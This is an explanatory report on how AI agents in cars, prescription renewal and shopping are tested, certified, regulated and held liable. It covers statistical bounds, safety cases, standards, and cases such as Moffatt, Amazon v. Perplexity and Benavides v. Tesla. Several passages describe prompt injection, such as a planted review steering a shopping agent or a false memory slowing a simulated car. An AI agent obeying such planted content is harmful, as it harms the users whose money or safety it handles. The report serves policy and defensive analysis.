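(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

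| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If Utah's physicians reviewed 250 renewals and found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be anywhere from zero to 1.2%. A single serious error among the 250 would raise the upper limit to about 1.9%. A shop might accept a 1.2% chance that its agent picks the wrong brand of kettle, but few clinics would accept that rate for dangerous prescriptions.

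In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to road deaths. The US rate at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take the same fleet about 400 years.

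The current US rate hardly changes this. The required mileage grows as human drivers get safer. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, which raises the requirement to about 294 million miles. The rate is usually higher in the second half of the year, so a full year is a fairer basis. For 2025, NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) gives 1.10, or about 272 million miles.

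Waymo's cars have driven about 271 million miles without a driver, but the formula applies only if there are no deaths, and those miles combine many versions of the software. Common harms take far fewer miles to study. At the rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, about 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough. They still conclude that test-driving alone can't demonstrate safety from deaths and injuries before release, partly because real cars will have some failures.

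### Attackers and updates break the formula

The formula applies only if the test cases are a fair sample of what the agent will meet. An attacker deliberately looks for inputs that make the agent fail. Suppose one phrasing in a million hijacks an agent. The agent would have a 97% chance of passing 30,000 randomly chosen tests, but an attacker who found such a phrasing could keep using it.

Adaptive attacks give better evidence than additional random tests, provided that testers report how much time, access and skill they had.

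Updates cause a different problem, because the earlier cases came from a system no longer in use. If a shop handles 10,000 orders a month and its agent's model changes every month, counting orders cannot bring the upper bound for the current version below about 0.03%. Ghosh and colleagues warn that updates to models, tools or code can make an assessment obsolete soon after testers finish it.

The shop doesn't have to discard all its old test evidence when the agent's model changes. If separate software adds up the basket and blocks wrong totals, the new model doesn't affect that software, so earlier tests of it still count. But the shop needs to know when the model changes, so its contract should stop the supplier from replacing the model without notice.

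### Right once or right every time

Repeating a test doesn't always add much evidence. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers asked each question six times and calculated how likely a model was to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers.

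The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right, but averaged only 86% on the stricter measure. The table shows a wider range of models.

| Model | One try | Same question, 4 out of 4 | Four variants, 16 out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
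| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra usually got a question right every time or wrong every time, so asking again revealed little. Changing the question slightly lowered its score more than repeating it did. For a model like this, running 250 cases four times each is closer to testing 250 cases once than to testing 1,000 different cases. GPT-6 Luna often changed its answer to the same question, so repeated tests would reveal more of its errors.

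Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model on an earlier panel had answered wrongly, so these scores don't measure the error rate in everyday use. People also make mistakes: individual volunteers got 91% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models did. The study didn't test whether people could get 16 out of 16.

The exam also involved no tools or long tasks. Still, about 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, and an agent could make similar errors when it works from screenshots or, like Doctronic's, reads the dose from a photo of a pill bottle.

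### Making the argument explicit

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a defined setting. It breaks that claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles that the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, is built around a safety case. The standard lists topics the argument has to cover, and requires independent assessment and continued measurement after release. It doesn't set a number of test miles or a pass mark.

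The same approach can work outside cars. Suppose a clinic wants its AI to renew one blood pressure drug without advance review. Its main claim might be that, for adults on a stable dose, fewer than 1 in 1,000 renewals contain an error that could cause serious harm. An outline could look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can't change the drug or dose | Inspection of the software that sends orders, and attempts to get altered orders past it | Another route to the pharmacy |
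| The AI rarely renews when it should stop | 3,000 randomly chosen cases with no serious error, judged by physicians who haven't seen the AI's answer | Test results missing from the record |
| Deceiving the AI doesn't get someone a drug they weren't prescribed | Outside red-teaming, and a check against pharmacy records | A stolen identity |
| The clinic would notice harm and could stop the system | Follow-up calls to patients, and a practice shutdown | Patients who don't answer |
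| The claims still hold after an update | Retesting before each release | A change of model without notice |

Only the second row relies on the 3/*n* rule, which gives the 3,000 cases. For the first row, engineers can inspect a small piece of ordinary software and test it directly. A practical reason to limit an agent's powers is that the clinic then has less to prove about the model.

The main objection to safety cases is that the company making one already wants to conclude that its product is safe. After years of work on a product, a company tends to look for evidence that it is safe and explain away evidence that it isn't. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long warned about this bias. It affected the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles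 Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the most serious dangers.

The usual safeguard is independent review by people who look for reasons to reject the argument, but this can fail. Haddon-Cave found that the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case had also failed. A reviewer needs enough time, access to the system itself and the power to delay a release. Writing down in advance what would disprove each claim, as in the last column above, also makes a bad argument harder to defend.

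### Voluntary tests and certificates

Singapore has one of the more developed programmes for outside testing. In February 2025 the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and its AI Verify Foundation began a pilot that matched companies using AI with specialist testers. The foundation reports that 17 companies and 16 testers had joined by May. The continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, began on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

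GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* reports that the programme has tested 30 applications, including agents, from 14 sectors since the pilot began. According to Singapore's Economic Development Board, the pilot found that people were essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting the results.

Testers use a voluntary guide called the Starter Kit, which covers four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to hostile prompts. A refund sent to the wrong customer doesn't fit neatly under any of them, so a company also needs to test its agent's actions. The foundation's list of further considerations includes financial harm, health and human oversight.

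Google and three Singapore agencies ran a separate AI Agents Sandbox to see how agents behave in real settings, and published the outcome in May 2026. *AI Agents Sandbox* (2026), a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, reports strong potential for automation and public services, along with risks in oversight, cybersecurity and privacy.

Certification schemes differ in what they certify:

| Scheme | What it examines | What the public can usually see |
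|---|---|---|
| AI TAP, Singapore | The competence of testing firms | Which firms it recognises |
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard | How an organisation manages AI | The certificate, but not the full audit |
| AIUC-1, an industry standard launched in 2025 | Safeguards and test results for a particular agent | The certificate, but not the full test results |

AI Verify Foundation (2026) presents AI TAP as a way for companies to find credible testers, but recognizing a testing firm doesn't certify the agents that firm tests. Similarly, a hospital software company could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still sell an agent that confuses two patients, because the standard covers the company's procedures.

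AIUC-1 comes closer to what a buyer wants to know, and it requires new tests every three months. The company behind it also arranges insurance for agents. Insurers have a reason to want honest tests because they pay when an insured agent fails, but anyone who sells certificates has a reason to let customers pass. Buyers can judge a certificate better if they ask for the exact version of the agent tested, the tools it could use, the number of test cases and attacks, and every failure.

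## What do the rules require, and who pays for harm?

The sector and country determine whether an AI agent needs approval before use. European authorities approve cars before sale, while American carmakers certify their own. Medical regulators in both Europe and the United States review most software that makes treatment decisions, but shopping agents generally need no approval in either place. When an agent causes harm, courts mostly apply older laws on negligence, contracts and defective products, which protect people much better against injuries than against bad purchases.

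The table shows the position in December 2026.

| System | Approval before use | Security duty | Incident reporting | Who may have to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, EU | Yes | Certified cybersecurity management | Attacks, at least once a year | Manufacturer or driver |
| Car, US | No federal approval, but some states require permits for driverless cars | No general federal cybersecurity standard | Certain crashes involving driving automation | Manufacturer, operator or driver |
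| Medical device software, EU | Usually | Part of the device's safety requirements | Serious incidents | Manufacturer or clinician |
| Medical device software, US | Usually, above the lowest risk class | Security plan for connected devices | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Manufacturer or clinician |
| AI prescribing, Utah | State agreement; federal role disputed | Terms of the agreement | Monthly reports to the state | Probably the company, but untested |
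| Shopping agent, US and EU | No | General consumer, payment and data law | Data breaches, but not bad purchases | Unsettled |

### Four ways to lose the headlights

Carmakers use separate engineering standards for different causes of danger. For example, each standard covers a different possible cause of the Lynk & Co incident, in which the car turned off its headlights after a request about the reading light.

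| Standard | What it covers | How the headlights might go off |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | A chip fails |
| ISO 21448 | Unsafe behaviour without a fault, including foreseeable misuse | The voice system misinterprets a request |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components | The speech model learned from too few recordings of noisy cars |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity over the vehicle's whole life | A stranger sends a forged command |

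Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. Worse hazards get stricter requirements. The standard covers hazards caused by malfunctions, but a language model can misinterpret a sentence without malfunctioning, so engineers also need ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on training data, testing and monitoring.

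Teams need more than one standard to address some failures. For example, an attacker could plant a false memory like the one that slowed a simulated car to 40 km/h. If a team assigned this problem only to its cybersecurity staff, it might never ask why the car acted on an unverified claim.

The four standards are voluntary, but regulators accept them as evidence of good practice and carmakers write them into contracts with suppliers.

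### Approval in Europe, self-certification in America

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of selling a car in the countries that apply it. The manufacturer must first show an approval authority that it has a system for finding and managing cyber risks, including those from suppliers and online services. The authority then approves each type of vehicle. Afterwards the manufacturer must watch for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. The EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. The regulation dates from 2020, before carmakers began installing language-model assistants, and contains no specific test for prompt injection.

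A UN forum approved newer rules for self-driving cars on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the draft, numbered 185, becomes binding unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months of 30 July. It can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Any country that objects, or gives notice that it won't apply the rules yet, is exempt.

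Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to present a safety case, as under UL 4600, and run a safety management system. The draft covers passenger and goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It deals with the driving system, so an assistant that only opens the glovebox would still fall under other rules.

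The forum also adopted a parallel set of rules, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, for countries that don't use the UN approval system. Such a regulation applies to carmakers only once a country writes it into national law. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) report support from carmakers in the US, China and elsewhere, and expect Canada to update its own standards in the coming years.

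The US is outside the approval system. American carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, none of which tests how well a car drives itself. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, acts afterwards through investigations and recalls. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, so California was able to ban Waymo's from its freeways in November.

Since 2021 a federal order has also required companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. Under the 2025 version, they must report the most serious ones within five days. The order would not cover a crash like the one in China if no driving automation was in use, even if an AI assistant had turned off the headlights.

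### When software becomes a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. An agent that books appointments is not a device. A 2016 law also exempts some software that advises clinicians, if they can check the reasons for its advice themselves. Software that tells a patient how to change an insulin dose is not exempt, because the patient usually can't judge whether the advice is right.

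UpDoc, a diabetes app that the FDA cleared in December 2025, does this. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how it gives adults with type 2 diabetes insulin instructions based on a plan their healthcare provider has set. The company says it is the first cleared medical software with a language model that talks to patients. But the model only handles the conversation. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, and that the FDA cleared the app in the same category as drug dose calculators. An attacker who fooled the model couldn't make the algorithm use a different formula, although a false blood sugar reading might change the dose.

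Updates are a problem for any approval, because the regulator reviewed the old version. The FDA addresses this with a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and changes that stay within the plan need no new application. UpDoc has such a plan. A plan is harder to write for a model that belongs to another company, which may update it on its own schedule.

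The FDA is considering what else to ask of such systems. On 18 August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that would grade each function on two scales. The first is how much the software does, which ranges from giving information to urging the user to act, acting under supervision and acting alone. The second is how bad the consequences of a wrong output could be. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives an example where prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

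Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten kinds of test from the FDA's paper. One includes prompt injection and also counts refusing too many legitimate requests as a failure. Another checks whether agents notice errors in their tools and pause for a person to step in before doing something irreversible. Testers would examine the finished product rather than the model alone.

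The most contentious idea is to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, strongly supports this, arguing that a study before release tests one frozen version, while monitoring continues as the product and its patients change. That is a good argument for monitoring but a weaker one for lighter testing, because monitoring finds a fault only after patients have been exposed to it.

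The FDA's discussion paper says it is neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency took comments on it until 19 October. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper proposes no separate framework for agents and doesn't explain which functions count as devices. The law firm thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

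### Does a state's permission suffice?

Utah announced its prescription pilot two weeks after the FDA cleared UpDoc. Doctronic's system is meant to eventually decide on renewals by itself, which is more than UpDoc's does, but it has had less federal scrutiny. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

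Utah and Doctronic argue that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate by licensing doctors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can't waive the rules alone. It says the agency that regulates the profession must agree to each arrangement. An agreement gives permission to try the system, but the Utah Department of Commerce says it is not an endorsement or approval of the technology.

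Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that the renewal system meets the definition of a medical device in the FDA's own guidance. If so, Utah's waiver of its own rules isn't enough. The FDA's discussion paper gives this view some support by using prescribing as an example of what a device might do. But the paper doesn't specify which products are devices, so it doesn't settle whether the renewal system is one.

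A second difficulty is that federal law generally allows pharmacies to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer it. That condition is easy to meet while a physician approves every renewal, but once the AI issues renewals itself, someone has to argue that the AI counts as a licensed practitioner or that a human is still legally responsible for the order.

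A bill in Congress would allow AI to qualify as a practitioner, but it hadn't left committee by April. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that the AI would still need authorisation under state law. The bill as introduced in 2025 would also require FDA authorisation, so even its supporters are proposing stricter requirements than Utah's pilot meets. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

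The FDA hadn't publicly taken a side when the Inquirer published its report in July. A spokesperson said only that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and wanted to encourage innovation while keeping safety central. Presumably the FDA regards UpDoc as a dose calculator that can talk. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI companies, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services.

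Bressman would prefer a national licence for medical AI, with shared tests and continuing supervision, because a general model resembles a clinician more than a glucose monitor. The FDA's proposed tests are based on the same comparison. Licensing would suit systems that do many different tasks, but a doctor's licence depends on the person who passed the exam being the one who turns up to work. An AI system can change overnight, so the version in use may not be the one that was tested.

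Utah's later pilots have stricter terms. Nolla Health must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get the state's written approval before its acne app moves to each new stage, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). This process is a form of official approval, though the evidence comes from one company's first few hundred patients.

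### Two European laws for medical AI

The EU's medical device regulation covers software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Such software usually falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. Software belongs in class III, the strictest, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An AI that renews prescriptions for blood thinners could well fall into this class. Even if the software is approved, national laws decide who may prescribe.

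The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess, including some on training data, logs, human oversight and cybersecurity. These duties did not yet apply in December 2026. The original law starts them on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until 2 August 2028. So a clinic that buys a diagnostic agent today has to rely on the medical device rules.

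### Shopping without a licence

No regulator in the US or the EU has to test a shopping agent before it spends a customer's money. An agent that fills in a checkout form with the customer's card generally doesn't need a licence, as a bank or payment company does. The EU's AI Act doesn't normally classify shopping as a high-risk use. Its main relevant requirement, in force since 2 August 2026, is that people be told they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious.

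Private companies provide the closest thing to prior approval, as when Walmart decides which agents to admit. But customers can learn little from such a decision about whether an agent chooses well, because a retailer may care more about protecting its advertising income than another company's users.

General law still applies to agents, so companies may not deceive consumers about what an agent does and must protect personal data. Under EU data law, a company normally has 72 hours to tell the authorities about a breach that puts people at risk. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required makers of connected products, including many apps, to report security flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Nobody has to report when an agent buys the wrong product, so regulators have no count of how often this happens.

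This absence can be defended on the grounds that shops can refund purchases, and that requiring approval for every update could delay useful improvements by months. But that defence depends on customers getting their money back, and the law is unclear on whether they would.

### What NIST and OWASP recommend

Companies can get guidance on agents from two well-known sources, neither of which is legally binding by itself. OWASP, a non-profit group of software security specialists, published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The list begins with attackers changing an agent's goal, followed by misuse of tools and abuse of the agent's identity and permissions. It also includes memory poisoning, errors that spread between agents, and people trusting an agent too readily. The list is good for finding risks a team has overlooked, but it doesn't measure how often each attack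 succeeds or set an acceptable failure rate.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a general framework for managing AI risk in 2023. Its four parts cover assigning responsibility, identifying risks, measuring them and acting on them. In early 2026 NIST asked for evidence on the security of agents and began an initiative on agent standards. Part of the initiative covers how an agent proves its identity and whom it is acting for. A shop needs this proof to tell a customer's agent from a thief's, but an agent with a genuine identity can still be following a stranger's instructions.

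After an accident, a claimant might argue that a careful company would have followed voluntary guidance, and a company that did follow it can use that as evidence in its defence. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies a possible defence against some state claims if they follow NIST's guidance and find the problem themselves.

### A chatbot's promise and a browser's visit

Companies can't easily avoid responsibility for what their chatbots tell customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, the airline argued that it wasn't responsible for its chatbot's false statement about bereavement discounts, in effect describing the chatbot as a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument, found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal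 handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning would fit a shop's assistant that invents a returns policy.

An agent that a customer brings to the shop is different because the shop doesn't control it. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon tried to block Comet, a web browser whose AI assistant can shop for its user. Amazon won an injunction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against hacking. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August 2026.

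The ruling depended on how the assistant works. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the browser runs on the user's own computer and fetches Amazon's pages. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity, whose servers reply with instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not. They also worried that Amazon's reading of a criminal law could expose ordinary users to prosecution.

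On 10 September, an appeals court again rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The decision concerns an injunction, not a final judgment, and doesn't require Amazon to admit agents. A shop can still try to block them with technical measures or bring other legal claims. A court might also rule differently on an agent that runs in its provider's data centre and opens Amazon's pages from there.

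The ruling doesn't make users responsible for everything their agents do. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* quotes the judges as saying they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". ZwillGen notes that the court didn't decide whether a developer could be liable for its agent's actions under tort law, which covers negligence and similar wrongs.

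### A renewal and a crash

Utah's agreement deals with responsibility partly through insurance. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) reports that Doctronic must have malpractice cover that holds the AI to the standard of a physician. This makes it more likely that an injured patient could be compensated. But an insurer normally pays only if someone is legally liable, so the patient would still have to show that the renewal was careless and caused the injury. No court appears to have decided yet how to judge a mistake made by an AI prescriber.

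The state's promise not to enforce certain professional rules against Doctronic doesn't by itself stop a patient from suing. A patient might also blame the physician who approved the renewal or the pharmacist who filled it. As the pilot moves from advance review to occasional checks, fewer humans will share the blame, and the claim against the company should become simpler.

A driver's mistake doesn't necessarily protect the carmaker from liability. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerns a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driver assistance system, when he bent down to look for his phone. His car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

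In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, even though a driver using a Level 2 system must watch the road. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

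Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the case as pending in July. The Chamber argues that the verdict would impose a duty to add safety features that aren't standard in the industry. Three states, led by Florida, also want the verdict overturned or, failing that, the punitive damages cut to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court based that limit on only Tesla's share of the compensation, the total would fall from about $243 million to about $170 million.

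The appeal matters beyond Tesla because many agents use a similar arrangement, in which software does most of the work and a person is supposed to catch its errors. If the verdict stands, a company that designs a product to rely on human attention may have to pay part of the damages when that attention predictably fails. Plaintiffs could make the same argument about a renewal system with tired reviewers or a shopping agent that sends hundreds of approval requests, though a court would have to decide whether it succeeds under the relevant state's law.

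### What changes in the EU on 9 December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 that left it unclear whether software was a product. Member states must have put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on sale or into service after that date. It makes several changes that matter for agents:

- Software, including an AI system, counts as a product, and its developer counts as a manufacturer.
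- A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that comes from a later update, or from its failure to supply a needed security update.
- A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If a case is so complex that the claimant would struggle to prove it, the court can presume a defect or its link to the harm once the claimant shows that this is likely.
- Destroyed or corrupted personal files count as damage, and so does medically recognised psychological harm.

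Claimants have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If a hacker exploits a weakness that makes a product defective, the victim doesn't have to find the hacker before making a claim, and the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the hacker.

A car sold in November 2026 stays under the old rules, unless an update changes it so much that the law treats it as a new product. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a purely financial loss or a privacy breach alone. A separate proposal would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

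### A kettle that an attacker chose

Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to buy a well-reviewed kettle for up to $60 without asking again. A planted review leads the agent to buy a poor one for $55. The agent had permission to buy a kettle, stayed under the limit and used the right card.

Whoever planted the review is the obvious person to blame. American consumer-protection rules have banned fake reviews since October 2024, and tricking someone out of money may also be fraud. But the attacker may be anonymous or abroad, and $55 wouldn't cover the cost of finding them.

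The user might ask the card company for a refund. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but a purchase is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Here the user gave the agent authority, so the claim would probably fail. A signed payment mandate would weaken the claim further because it is proof of that authority. The user would have a better case if the agent had spent $900 against a $60 limit.

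A claim against the shop depends on what the shop did. If the shop described the kettle falsely, the customer can complain. If the shop's own assistant repeated the planted claim to the customer, *Moffatt* suggests that the shop might be liable. But if the shop described the kettle accurately and a stranger's review misled the customer's own agent, the shop has apparently broken no promise.

The user's remaining option is to argue that the agent's provider knew about prompt injection and protected its customers badly. The Ninth Circuit left such claims open, but courts are often reluctant to award damages for negligence that causes only financial loss, and the provider's terms may limit what it owes. The new EU directive wouldn't help, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

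EU customers have a much simpler remedy because they can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter who misled the agent. They only have to notice the problem in time, though they may have to pay for the return. The US has no general federal equivalent, so American customers depend on the shop's returns policy or on voluntary cover from the card company or the agent's provider.

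If the same kind of attack caused an injury, the victim would have more legal options. If a planted note led a clinical agent to choose the wrong drug, the patient could have a malpractice claim and, in the EU, a claim under the new directive if the software was defective. A passenger hurt when a forged message made a car brake could bring a similar product claim. Neither victim would have to show that anyone had exceeded a spending limit.
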